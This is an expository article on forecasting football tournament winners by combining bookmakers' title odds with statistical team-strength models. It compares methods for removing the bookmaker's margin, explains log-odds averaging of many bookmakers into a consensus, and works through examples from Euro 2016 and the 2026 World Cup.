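# Combining bookmaker title odds with statistical team-strength models to forecast football tournament winners

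## Title odds, team ratings and what a tournament forecast is

A football tournament forecast gives every team a probability of winning the title. Most such forecasts cover the World Cup and the European Championship (the Euro), where national teams first play in groups of four and the best advance to knockout rounds until one team remains. Before the 2026 World Cup, a group of statisticians including Achim Zeileis of the University of Innsbruck and Andreas Groll of TU Dortmund University gave Spain a 14.5% chance, England and France 12.4% each and Germany 11.2% (Zeileis, *Football meets machine learning*, 2026).

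There are two main ways to arrive at such numbers. *A Study on European Football Championships in the GLMM Framework* (Groll and Abedieh) distinguishes forecasts based on the "prospective" information in bookmakers' odds from forecasts based on regression models, which relate the goals in earlier matches to facts about the teams. The 2026 forecast uses both, but the work that led to it began with odds alone, in *Who is Going to Win the EURO 2008?* (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik, 2008).

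### Reading the odds

Bookmakers in continental Europe quote decimal odds, which give the total that a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake. Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, give the example of Sevilla at 2.20 to win a match. A successful €1 bet pays back €2.20, which is the €1 stake plus €1.20 profit. Traditional British odds give only the profit per unit staked, as a fraction (here 6/5), so adding 1 gives the decimal odds.

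The Sevilla price is an example of match odds, which are odds on a win, draw or loss after normal time in a single match. A knockout match that goes to extra time therefore counts as a draw, whoever eventually wins. Outright odds cover the whole tournament, and the bet wins only if the team takes the title. *Predictive Bookmaker Consensus Model for the UEFA Euro 2016* (Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik, 2016) lists the bookmaker bwin's outright odds before the tournament as 4.33 on France, 4.30 on Germany, 6.5 on Spain and 501 on Albania.

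The inverse of a team's decimal odds is its break-even probability, the chance of winning the team would need for a bet on it to break even on average. For France, this is 1/4.33, or 23.1%. To make money, a bookmaker has to quote odds whose break-even probabilities are, on the whole, higher than the teams' real chances. The inverses of bwin's odds on all 24 teams add up to about 1.14, although exactly one team wins the title and the real probabilities must add up to 1. The excess is the overround, the bookmaker's built-in margin, which forecasters have to remove to get implied probabilities. Its size varies a good deal. Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams (2020), in *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines*, found an average of about 4% on match results in two recent English seasons, while Forrest and Simmons found nearly 14% at one online bookmaker for Spanish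 matches in the early 2000s.

### From ratings to title probabilities

A team rating is a number that represents a team's strength, usually computed from its past results. The best known is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is a surprise. FIFA, football's world governing body, also publishes its own rating. To turn ratings into title probabilities, a forecaster needs a rule that converts two teams' ratings into probabilities for a match between them, and then a simulation of the tournament.

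Zeileis (2026), in *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning*, compares the match rule to rolling two loaded dice, one for each team, that show goals instead of the numbers 1 to 6. For the opening match of the 2026 World Cup, the model predicted an average of 1.9 goals for Mexico and 0.7 for South Africa. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, turns each average into a probability for every possible number of goals. If the two counts are independent, a goalless draw has a probability of e^(−1.9) × e^(−0.7), about 7%, and a 1–0 win for Mexico has a probability of about 14%. Adding up the scorelines for each result gives 65% for a Mexican win, 21% for a draw and 14% for a South African win.

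Each run of the simulation uses the team strengths to draw a random result for every group match, works out the group tables under the official rules, and then simulates the knockout rounds until there is a champion. Zeileis and his co-workers repeat this 100,000 times, and the share of runs in which Spain wins is Spain's title probability. The sampling error on a figure like 14.5% is then only about 0.1 percentage points. More runs would reduce this sampling error, but not errors in the team strengths.

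Forecasts differ in how they settle drawn knockout matches. The Innsbruck and Dortmund model simulates extra time and uses a coin flip only for the penalty shootout. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026), a forecast built on the history of teams' Elo ratings and on 7,082 matches since 2010, decides the match by coin flip as soon as normal time ends level. This slightly favours weaker teams, since a stronger side would win extra time more often than not.

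The simulation also gives each team's chance of reaching every earlier stage, and these figures help to explain why title probabilities are so low. In the Euro 2016 simulation by Zeileis and colleagues, France reached the round of 16 in 97.8% of runs, the quarterfinals in 71.7%, the semifinals in 51.7% and the final in 32.5%, and won the title in 21.2%. France was a clear favourite in each knockout match, with a chance of roughly 63 to 73% of getting through, but still failed to win the title in about four runs out of five. Groll says in the University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup* that the top favourite's chance of the title is usually no more than 20%. The chance is lower at the 2026 World Cup, which has been enlarged to 48 teams and has five knockout rounds. A team with a 70% chance of winning each knockout match has a 24% chance of getting through four rounds, but only a 17% chance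 of getting through five.

### Why forecasters use odds

Ratings and a simulation are enough to produce a forecast. The main argument for also using bookmakers' odds is that bookmakers lose money when they misjudge a team's chances. A bookmaker who quotes 5.00 on a team whose real chance is 25% pays out 1.25 on average for every unit staked, and well-informed bettors will readily take that bet. Zeileis and colleagues base their method on this incentive, arguing that bookmakers have to judge every possible outcome of the tournament and lose money if their odds are too high or too low.

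The other argument is that odds can reflect information that ratings miss. An Elo rating does not change when a team's best striker is injured in training a week before the tournament, but the odds can change the same day. According to the University of Innsbruck's *Most Likely EURO 2012 Final*, a press article on an earlier forecast, bookmakers consider short-term events such as injuries as well as historical data. They also know the squads and the draw, which determines the groups and each team's possible later opponents. The draw is a smaller advantage because a simulation based on ratings also takes it into account. Past results are also a fairly noisy guide in football. As Groll and Abedieh point out, chance plays a larger role than in basketball or handball, because so few goals are scored that a single incident can settle a match. National teams also play far fewer matches than clubs,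 so the noise takes years to average out.

Odds and ratings mostly agree. For Euro 2016, ranking the 24 teams by the strength inferred from their odds and by Elo rating gave a rank correlation of 0.896, where 1 would mean the same order. The odds put Wales higher than its Elo rating did, and Portugal lower. Wales reached the semifinals and Portugal won the tournament, so the results did not clearly favour either method.

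### Are odds hard to beat?

A single tournament has too few matches to show whether bookmakers or statistical models forecast better, so the early evidence comes from league football. *Odd-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) compared published odds with a statistical model on nearly 10,000 English matches. Earlier research had found that a statistical model did better than newspaper tipsters, and the general view was that statistics outperform expert judgement. The model in the 2005 paper was a strong benchmark. According to Graham Kendall's summary, it used data from fifteen seasons and accounted for factors such as how much a match mattered to each team and whether a team was still in the FA Cup, the main English knockout competition.

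The model forecast better than the odds at the start of the five seasons studied (1998–99 to 2002–03), but worse by the end. Forrest and colleagues note that competition between bookmakers grew over the same years, which probably made imprecise odds more expensive for them. This fits the argument that having money at stake produces good forecasts, but a trend over five seasons in one country is weak evidence for it.

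Adding the odds to the model improved its forecasts, so the odds-setters had information that its many variables did not capture. The model also seems to have contained information missing from the odds. Betting indiscriminately lost about 12% of stakes, roughly the bookmaker's margin, while always backing the outcome with the highest expected return according to the model would have lost only 0.2%. Kendall concludes that the best forecast uses both the model and the odds.

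Later studies mostly confirm that match odds are good forecasts. Reade and colleagues review several, including Angelini and De Angelis's study of eleven European leagues from 2006 to 2017, which found the betting markets efficient in most countries, meaning that the odds had no systematic error to exploit. However, odds carry little information about which matches will end in a draw. In their own test on 760 Premier League matches, Reade and colleagues found no general bias in the odds on results. A standard goal model forecast exact scorelines better than the odds did, but betting on its forecasts would still not have made money. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) argues that if odds contained a systematic error, a model trained only on the odds should learn to correct it and become more accurate than the bookmaker. With enough test data, such a model appeared to be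 unattainable.

### Reasons for doubt

Bookmakers set odds to make a profit, and the most profitable odds may not be the most accurate. In *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, Levitt (2004) found that bookmakers in American football betting predict games better than their customers do and take large positions on the outcome. This differs from the common view that bookmakers adjust prices until they earn the same whichever side wins. Forrest and Simmons report that British bookmakers regularly win or lose enough on England's matches to affect their annual profit. These bookmakers therefore do not move the odds far enough to deter patriotic bets.

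A team's popularity can bias its odds in either direction. If supporters overrate their team, a bookmaker can shorten its odds and they will bet anyway, which makes the implied probability too high. But supporters who would never bet against their own team may not bet at all when the odds are poor, or may find better odds at a rival firm. The bookmaker may then profit from offering them longer odds, which makes the implied probability too low. Forrest and Simmons found this second pattern in 1,510 Spanish league matches and again in Scotland. In the season they kept back for testing, bets on clubs whose average home crowd exceeded the opponent's by more than 20,000 lost 2.3%, compared with about 16% for random bets, although there were only 70 such bets.

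Both patterns occur with national teams. In *Against All Odds?*, Braun and Kvasnicka used odds from one bookmaker in each of twelve countries on 218 qualifying matches for Euro 2008 to test whether each priced its own national team differently from bookmakers in countries not involved in the match. Seven did. In home matches, the Bulgarian and Danish bookmakers put their own team's chance of winning about 5 percentage points higher than neutral bookmakers did, and the Swedish bookmaker put its team's chance nearly 4 points lower. The English and German bookmakers showed no clear bias. A forecaster therefore cannot apply one fixed correction for popularity. Averaging odds from bookmakers in several countries should cancel some of the local biases, but if bettors everywhere favour a team such as Brazil, averaging will not remove that bias.

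Another suspected distortion is the favourite-longshot bias, a tendency for bets on unlikely outcomes to be worse value than bets on favourites, but the findings conflict. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* reports a strong bias in 150,000 bets on football results, but none in Asian handicap betting on the same matches, where one team starts with a notional goal deficit and customers are very sensitive to price. Reade and colleagues found the bias in odds on exact scorelines but not in odds on results, and *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* attributes apparent errors at long odds to small samples. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) still describes the evidence on whether betting markets are efficient as mixed. The dispute matters more for outright odds than for match odds because most teams in a tournament are longshots. At Euro 2016, 15 of the 24 teams had a title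 chance below 2%. If the odds overstate all the longshots' chances, the probabilities derived from them will be too low for the favourites.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns match odds. Outright odds are much harder to test, since each tournament produces only one winner.

### The process in order

A forecast that combines title odds with models of team strength goes through seven steps.

1. Collect outright odds on every team from many bookmakers. There were 19 of them for Euro 2016 and 24 for the 2026 World Cup.
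2. Remove each bookmaker's margin, so that its probabilities add up to 1.
3. Average the bookmakers' probabilities into one figure per team, the bookmaker consensus. For France in 2016 it was 21.5%.
4. Infer abilities, by searching for the team strengths with which a simulated tournament reproduces the consensus. This separates how good a team is from how kind the draw has been to it.
5. Add other estimates of strength, from past results, individual players' performances and the squad's market value, and let a machine-learning model trained on earlier tournaments weigh them. The forecasts for 2008 to 2016 that relied on odds alone had no such step.
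6. Simulate the tournament, typically 100,000 times.
7. Score the forecast afterwards. One champion says very little about a list of title probabilities, so forecasters also check the probabilities they gave for individual matches.

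## Collecting title odds and removing the bookmaker's margin

A forecaster needs each bookmaker's outright odds on every team, all taken at about the same time. Odds-comparison websites make this easy by listing many bookmakers' current odds side by side. For *Home Victory for Brazil in the 2014 FIFA World Cup*, Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik (2014) collected odds from 22 bookmakers using one such site and bwin's own website. The same group has used much the same method for other tournaments.

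| Tournament | Bookmakers | Date of odds | Days before opening match | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 2008 | 45 | – | – | – |
| World Cup 2014 | 22 | 19 May 2014 | 24 | 15.0% |
| Euro 2016 | 19 | 22 May 2016 | 19 | 15.1% |
| World Cup 2018 | 26 | 20 May 2018 | 25 | 15.2% |
| Euro 2020 (played in 2021) | 19 | 31 May 2021 | 11 | 17.3% |
| World Cup 2026 | 24 | – | – | – |

*Predicting the Winner of the EURO 2008* (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik, 2008) gives the 2008 figure, and *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (Groll, Hvattum and colleagues, 2021) gives the 2021 figures. The 26 sources used in *Probabilistic forecasts for the 2018 FIFA World Cup* (Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik, 2018) include betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other and the operator takes a commission. R-bloggers' *The Poisson distribution* gives the date of the 2018 estimates.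 The University of Innsbruck's *Probabilistic forecasting for the 2018 FIFA World Cup* gives the margin and provides the raw odds as a data file, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The date matters because odds collected three weeks before a tournament miss any later injuries.

The number of bookmakers can also overstate the number of independent opinions. In the odds that Zeileis and colleagues list for Euro 2016, 32Red's prices match Unibet's on all 24 teams, and Betfred's match totesport's. The prices of 10Bet and ComeOn differ on only two teams, Austria (41 and 23) and Albania (501 and 101). Firms that agree this closely probably share a source of odds, so the 19 bookmakers represent at most 16 or 17 separate opinions. ComeOn's 101 on Albania is far from every other firm's price and may be a recording error.

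Title odds for older tournaments are harder to find. Groll and colleagues needed odds for Euro 2004 to train their machine-learning model, but could not find any online collection. The German state betting agency ODDSET sent them its odds on request, so one firm's odds represent the whole market for that tournament. Four British high-street bookmakers also offered title odds, which Goddard and Thomas studied in *The Efficiency of the UK Fixed-Odds Betting Market for Euro 2004*.

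### How large the margin is

There are several ways to express a bookmaker's margin, and they give different numbers. The simplest is the sum of the inverse odds minus 1, which is 14.4% for bwin's Euro 2016 odds. Another is the share of stakes that the bookmaker expects to keep. Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, points out that many online calculators confuse the two. If the inverse odds add up to 1.1, the bookmaker expects to keep 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1% of stakes, not 10%. The same formula gives 12.6% for bwin.

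Even this formula is correct only if the bookmaker takes the same percentage from every bet. *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2025) shows that when bets on longshots carry a larger margin than bets on favourites, the average loss across the available bets is higher than the formula gives. The paper finds this pattern in football and tennis.

Typical margins on title odds are more than twice the average margin on match odds. In *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, Whelan (2024) found an average margin of 6.9% across 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues, ranging from 4.8% in the English Premier League to 9.3% in the fourth tier of Scottish football. A poor method of removing the margin therefore causes larger errors in title probabilities than in match probabilities.

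### The model of Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik

The bookmaker consensus forecasts all remove the margin in the way set out by Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2010), in *Forecasting sports tournaments by ratings of (prob)abilities*. The starting point is the fair price of a bet. If a team wins the title with probability p, a bet on it breaks even when the profit per unit staked is (1 − p)/p. A team with a 20% chance should therefore pay a profit of 4. The model has the bookmaker return the stake in full but pay only a share δ (delta) of the fair profit:

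quoted odds = δ × (1 − p)/p + 1

With δ = 0.856, the team with a 20% chance has quoted odds of 4.42 instead of 5. Solving the equation for p gives the implied probability:

p = δ / (δ + quoted odds − 1)

The forecaster does not know δ, but assumes that each bookmaker uses the same δ for all teams. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, only one value of δ fits each bookmaker's odds. With δ = 1, the formula gives the plain inverse odds, which for bwin add up to 1.144. Reducing δ to 0.9 lowers the total to about 1.04, and at 0.856 it reaches 1. France, at odds of 4.33, then has a probability of 0.856/4.186, or 20.4%.

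The margins in the table are values of 1 − δ, which Zeileis and colleagues call the overround. For bwin it is 14.4%, the same as the excess of the inverse odds. The two are different measures, but they are usually close in a large field. A bettor's average loss per unit staked is (1 − δ)(1 − p), so it varies from team to team. A bet on Albania loses 14.4% on average, but a bet on France loses only 11.5%, because the returned stake, which the bookmaker does not cut, makes up more of the payout on a favourite.

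The model also suits the next step of the forecast, which averages log-odds across bookmakers, because removing the margin shifts every team's log-odds by the same amount, log δ.

### Proportional scaling and the power method

The most common method is simpler. Proportional scaling divides each inverse by the sum of all the inverses:

p = (1/odds) / sum of inverse odds

France's title probability is 0.2309/1.144, or 20.2%. This is correct if every bet loses the same percentage on average, here 12.6%. For outsiders the result is almost the same as with the δ model, because the returned stake is a negligible part of a payout at odds of 501.

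The power method raises all the inverse odds to the same exponent k:

p = (1/odds)^k

The forecaster increases the exponent k from 1 until the probabilities add up to 1. A power above 1 shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so the method takes relatively more from outsiders than from favourites. For bwin, k is about 1.059, which gives France a probability of 21.2%. The method assumes that one exponent describes the distortion at all prices and that no further scaling is necessary.

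Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, tested this assumption with a version of the power method that fits the exponent to past results and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the inverse odds raised to this exponent added up to between 0.95 and 0.98 on average, depending on the bookmaker. The plain power method requires a sum of 1, so a pure power law does not quite fit match odds.

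### Shin's model of insider betting

The economist Hyun Song Shin proposed a model in the early 1990s in which bookmakers shorten the odds on outsiders to protect themselves from people with inside information. In Whelan's description of the model, a fraction z of all stakes comes from insiders who already know the winner. The other bettors are each certain that a particular competitor will win, and the share of them backing each competitor equals its true probability p of winning. The bookmaker knows these probabilities but cannot tell who the insiders are.

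If a team with probability p wins, the bookmaker has to pay the insiders, who make up z of the stakes, and the ordinary bettors who backed that team, who make up (1 − z)p. Multiplying by the chance that the team wins gives an expected payout of odds × [zp + (1 − z)p²]. The bookmaker chooses odds that minimise the total payout, subject to a limit on the sum of the inverse odds. In the solution, each team's inverse odds are proportional to

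√(zp + (1 − z)p²)

Without insiders, z is 0 and the expression reduces to p, which is proportional scaling. With insiders, the term zp matters most when p is small. Insiders bet only on the winner, so they collect at very long odds if an outsider wins. The bookmaker therefore quotes shorter odds on outsiders to limit the payout.

A further assumption, that the bookmaker makes no profit on average, allows the forecaster to work backwards from the odds. If B is the sum of the inverse odds, the implied probability is

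p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)(1/odds)²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

A computer then finds the value of z at which the probabilities add up to 1. For bwin's odds, z is about 0.73%.

Whelan argues that z has little to do with insiders. Bookmakers make a profit; Flutter, the owner of Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of the stakes in its British and Irish sports betting business in 2023. The formula for z assumes that bookmakers make no profit, so it attributes their margin to insiders. In Whelan's simulations, the formula indicates insiders even when there are none. Across the football matches in Whelan's data, z and the overround had a correlation of 0.99.

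When all n outcomes have the same odds, Shin's formula reduces to z = (B − 1)/(n − 1), the overround divided by one less than the number of outcomes, so a given overround produces a smaller z when there are more outcomes. For three outcomes and an overround of 6.9%, z is about 3.5%, the same as the average in Whelan's football data. For 24 teams and bwin's overround of 14.4%, it is 0.6%, not far from the actual 0.73%. Taken literally, these values imply that insiders are five times as common in match betting as in title betting, which would be odd.

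Goto and colleagues raise another objection to Shin's model. They prove that fewer insiders mean a smaller margin in the model, and argue that markets with small margins should therefore have less accurate odds, but they found no significant correlation between margin and accuracy. Shin's formula could still correct the odds in roughly the right way even if the model is wrong about insiders.

### One bookmaker's odds under four methods

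The table shows each method applied to bwin's odds on all 24 teams at Euro 2016. The outsiders are the 15 teams with odds of 51 or longer, from Poland to Albania.

| Team | Odds | Inverse odds | Proportional | δ model | Power | Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.33 | 23.1% | 20.2% | 20.4% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Spain | 6.5 | 15.4% | 13.4% | 13.5% | 13.8% | 14.1% |
| England | 9.0 | 11.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
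| Portugal | 21 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Poland | 51 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Ireland | 151 | 0.66% | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.49% | 0.36% |
| Albania | 501 | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 15 outsiders together | – | 15.0% | 13.1% | 12.9% | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| All 24 teams | – | 114.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of method matters little for the favourites. France's probability varies by about one percentage point between methods, which is less than the variation between bookmakers. Coral quoted 3.75 on France and Paddy Power 4.50, which are 26.7% and 22.2% as inverse odds. The four methods give almost the same probability for Portugal, the eventual champion.

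The relative differences are large for outsiders. Albania's chance of winning the title is about 1 in 570 under proportional scaling but 1 in 2,200 under Shin's model. This is because when p is much smaller than z, the term zp dominates under the square root, so the inverse odds vary with the square root of p. Doubling a team's odds then cuts its probability to about a quarter, instead of a half as under proportional scaling.

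These probabilities also imply very different losses for bettors. A bet on Albania at 501 would lose 13% of the stake on average under proportional scaling, 14% under the δ model, 31% under the power method and 77% under Shin's model. For France the corresponding losses are 13%, 11%, 8% and 8%. The choice of method therefore depends largely on how much more bettors actually lose on outsiders than on favourites.

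### Why outsiders may be poor value

The favourite-longshot bias could arise without insiders. Whelan describes a model in which bettors are right on average about a team's chances but disagree with each other. Suppose their estimates lie within 6 percentage points of the truth. The most optimistic bettors would put a team's chance at 86% when it is really 80%, which is only slightly too high, but at 26% when it is really 20%, which overrates the team by almost a third. The bookmaker can therefore quote much worse odds on the weaker team, relative to its true chance, and still find customers.

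In this model, a bet on a team returns √(p/(p + 0.06)) per unit staked on average if the bookmaker is a monopolist with no costs. Bets on the stronger team lose about 4% and bets on the weaker team about 12%. The effect could be greater in a title market. If even a few people believe that Albania has a 1% chance when the true chance is 0.2%, very short odds on Albania can be profitable for the bookmaker.

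The odds that Zeileis and colleagues collected in 2014 give some support for this, because they include prices from a betting exchange, BETDAQ. It offered 4.00 on Brazil, the favourite, the same as the median of the 21 bookmakers. But it offered 134 on Russia, where the bookmakers' median was 81, and 162 on Switzerland, where it was 101. This suggests that the bookmakers took most of their margin from the outsiders. However, these prices come from only one exchange on one day, and such long odds may have been available only for small stakes.

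Exchanges also show the bias. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, purchases of longshots lost 36% on average by the time the outcome was known, while purchases of favourites gained about 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the longshot loss is wide, from 12% to 61%. The average longshot loss is closer to the losses implied by applying the power method to bwin's odds than to the uniform 13% implied by proportional scaling, but the comparison is only suggestive because Polymarket's contracts are not bookmakers' title bets.

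In a match, even the least likely of the three outcomes usually has a chance of several percent. In a tournament, many teams have only a tiny chance of winning the title, and the errors on these chances add up. For bwin's Euro 2016 odds, switching from proportional scaling to Shin's model shifts about 3 percentage points of title probability from the 15 outsiders to the leading teams. The 2026 World Cup has 48 teams, so there are more small probabilities to misjudge.

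### Which method works best?

Researchers have mostly compared the methods on single matches, which supply thousands of results. *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) concludes that proportional scaling produces biased probabilities. The differences between proportional scaling, Shin's model and regression models were large enough to reverse the conclusions of research on how uncertain matches are. Štrumbelj also found evidence against the claim that bookmakers favour better-supported teams, so some of the popularity effects reported for match odds may depend on how researchers removed the margin.

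Goto and colleagues made the largest recent comparison, using 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024 and the odds of five bookmakers. They scored each method by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the result that occurred, so lower is better. Proportional scaling did worst for every bookmaker. The power method scored best for Bet365 and William Hill, and the paper's own new method scored best for the other three.

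However, the gains were tiny. For bwin, log-loss fell from 1.00417 with proportional scaling to 1.00350 with the power method, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual result from 36.63% to 36.66%. This difference is detectable in a sample of this size, but it would hardly change a match forecast.

The study also measured the bias directly by fitting the power method's exponent to past results, where an exponent of 1 would mean no favourite-longshot bias. The estimates ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten, with bwin at 1.12. Reade and colleagues found no such bias in 760 matches, but that was too few to rule out a small one. Pinnacle, unlike most bookmakers, accepts bets from people who win consistently, so its low estimate fits the idea that the bias is weaker where customers care most about price.

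The methods that correct the bias by taking more from longshots all tended to predict too few draws, while proportional scaling got the number about right. Draws usually have fairly long odds, but according to Goto and colleagues they probably carry less of the bias than wins do. A title has no equivalent of a draw, but the finding suggests that two outcomes at the same odds can be distorted by different amounts.

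Results from other sports are mixed. In *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market*, Candila and Scognamillo designed a method to handle heavy underdogs. It forecast better than the alternatives, but they tested it on the same matches they had used to develop it. *The Relationship Between Expected Victory Margins and Estimated Win Probabilities*, from the blog MatterOfStats, covers Australian rules football, where bettors choose between two teams. There, proportional scaling generally does at least as well as the power method and Shin's model.

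The best method for match odds may not be the best for title odds. For example, a new method by Goto and colleagues lowers all the inverse odds by the same number of standard errors, on the theory that bookmakers want to be equally confident of a profit on each outcome. The amount subtracted is nearly the same for every longshot, which works when all the inverse odds are fairly large. On bwin's title odds, it would subtract about 0.6 percentage points from each outsider's inverse odds and leave Hungary, Northern Ireland and Albania with negative probabilities. Goto and colleagues revert to proportional scaling in such cases, which made up less than 0.1% of their matches. Their theory is also doubtful because they derive it from the idea that bookmakers aim for the same profit whatever the result, which conflicts with Levitt's finding that bookmakers take large positions.

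Researchers cannot test title odds this way, because they would need results from about 6,000 tournaments to tell whether favourites like France win 20.2% or 21.2% of the time. For Euro 2004, Goddard and Thomas instead built a model from the match results of 15 earlier tournaments, simulated the championship, and compared the simulated title probabilities with the odds of the four British bookmakers. They found no sign that the bookmakers had underestimated Greece, the outsider that won, but the odds on Portugal, the host, seemed to make too little allowance for home advantage. This method cannot distinguish a bookmaker's error from an error in the simulation.

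The consensus forecasts have always used the δ model, and the University of Innsbruck's *Machine learning of a 2022 FIFA World Cup multiverse* and Zeileis's 2026 forecast still remove the margin before averaging. The δ model corrects only very mildly for the favourite-longshot bias. If title odds are as distorted as the exchange prices from 2014 suggest, the consensus underestimates the leading teams' chances by about a percentage point and considerably overestimates the weakest teams' chances.

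## Averaging many bookmakers into one consensus

Once the margins are out, the forecaster has a separate list of title probabilities from each bookmaker and has to merge them into one. Zeileis and colleagues do this by averaging log-odds instead of the probabilities themselves. The log-odds of a probability p are

log(p / (1 − p))

using the natural logarithm. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 20% chance −1.39 and a 0.2% chance −6.21. For each team, the forecaster converts every bookmaker's probability to log-odds, takes the mean x, and converts it back to a probability with

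p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The table shows the calculation for the favourite and the weakest team at Euro 2016, using three of the 19 bookmakers and removing their margins with the δ model.

| Bookmaker | France: odds | Probability | Log-odds | Albania: odds | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral | 3.75 | 23.3% | −1.194 | 251 | 0.33% | −5.703 |
| Paddy Power | 4.50 | 19.7% | −1.404 | 501 | 0.17% | −6.366 |
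| ComeOn | 4.20 | 20.3% | −1.371 | 101 | 0.81% | −4.813 |
| Mean | – | 21.1% | −1.323 | – | 0.44% | −5.627 |

Converting the mean log-odds back to probabilities gives 21.0% for France, almost the same as the plain average of 21.1%. For Albania it gives 0.36%, while the plain average is 0.44%.

The difference arises because, for small probabilities, log-odds measure proportional gaps rather than gaps in percentage points. A bookmaker who gives Albania 0.8% is only 0.6 percentage points above one who gives it 0.2%, but rates its chances four times as high. Averaging the log-odds of such small probabilities is nearly the same as taking their geometric mean (multiplying n probabilities and taking the nth root), so a single high value has less influence than in a plain average. With all 19 bookmakers, ComeOn's suspicious price of 101 raises Albania's plain average by about 15% but its log-odds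 average by only about 8%. It would barely affect the median.

The consensus probabilities add up to slightly less than 100%, because when bookmakers disagree about a team with less than a 50% chance, averaging their log-odds gives a lower probability than averaging their probabilities directly. The Euro 2016 figures add up to about 99.6%. Rescaling them to 100% would raise France's chance by less than 0.1 percentage points.

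### The statistical model behind the average

In the 2008 report that introduced the method, Leitner and colleagues did not simply take a mean. They treated each bookmaker's odds as a noisy reading of a team's unknown true chance and fitted a mixed-effects model, which in its basic form is

log-odds of team i at bookmaker b = effect of team i + effect of bookmaker b + error

The forecaster wants to know the team effect. The bookmaker effect covers anything that shifts all of one firm's log-odds together, as a margin does under the δ model.

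"Mixed" means that the model combines fixed and random effects. The bookmaker effects were fixed, so the model estimated each one freely. The team effects were random, so the model treated the teams' strengths as draws from a common distribution and pulled each estimate slightly towards the overall average. The pull is stronger when a team's quotes are fewer and noisier, but it hardly matters with dozens of bookmakers. At Euro 2016 the consensus log-odds had a standard deviation of about 1.4 across teams, while bookmakers' log-odds for the same team typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3. With 19 quotes per team, a random effect would move each estimate less than 1% of the way to the average.

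The model changed over the next two years. The first report gave Germany an 18.7% chance of winning Euro 2008. By October 2008, Leitner and colleagues had added a fixed effect for each team's group, and Germany's figure was 17.6%. *Forecasting the Winner of the FIFA World Cup 2010* (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik, 2010) compared several versions, including some with effects for group and continental confederation. The selected version reversed the original roles of teams and bookmakers, using a fixed effect for each team and a random deviation for each bookmaker. It made Spain the favourite at 17.86%, ahead of Brazil at 15.27%.

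When every bookmaker quotes every team, the estimated team effect in this kind of model is the mean of that team's log-odds, so the later forecasts could use the simple average. The full model is still useful if some bookmakers leave out teams, because a team's simple average would then depend partly on which bookmakers quoted it.

### Consensus and agreement

Two teams can have the same average odds while bookmakers agree closely about one and disagree about the other. In *Bookmaker Consensus and Agreement for the UEFA Champions League 2008/09*, Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2009) compared a range of mixed-effects models and chose one in which each team has its own mean, for the consensus, and its own standard deviation, for the agreement across bookmakers.

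The teams' means and standard deviations turned out to be strongly correlated, so Leitner and colleagues could predict a team's standard deviation from its mean instead of estimating it separately. This gave a model with fewer parameters and the same consensus. They also report a high correlation between the consensus and the actual results, although for only one season.

The Euro 2016 odds show a similar link. Across the 19 bookmakers, the logarithm of the quoted profit has a standard deviation of 0.07 for France, 0.11 for Portugal and 0.42 for Albania (0.26 without ComeOn). Margins differ too little between firms to change this pattern. Bookmakers therefore disagree much more about outsiders in proportional terms, but more about favourites in percentage points, because 7% of France's chance is far more than 42% of Albania's.

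Bookmakers can agree closely and still be wrong. Some of their agreement comes from the limited set of prices they use. Eight of the 19 quoted exactly 4.00 on France, and twelve quoted exactly 501 on Albania. Before the 2026 World Cup, the American bookmaker FanDuel offered the same odds of 2,501 on 13 of the 48 teams, including Australia and Curaçao, according to Sports Illustrated's *Every Team's Odds to Win the 2026 World Cup* (2026). Those two teams are not equally strong, so odds this long show only that a team has almost no chance.

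### What averaging gains

Suppose each bookmaker's log-odds contain two errors, one that all bookmakers share and one of its own. Averaging n bookmakers divides the variance of the individual errors by n but leaves the shared error unchanged. The spread between bookmakers, about 0.07 for France, roughly indicates the size of the individual errors. Nobody can observe the shared error, because that would require knowing France's true chance of winning.

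If the shared error had a standard deviation of 0.15, a single bookmaker's total error would be √(0.15² + 0.07²), or 0.166. Averaging 19 bookmakers would reduce it to 0.151. The typical error in France's title probability would fall from about 2.8 percentage points to 2.5. The 19 bookmakers together would be about as accurate as 1.2 independent ones, and adding hundreds more would barely help. The 0.15 is only a guess, but any shared error clearly larger than the differences between firms gives much the same result.

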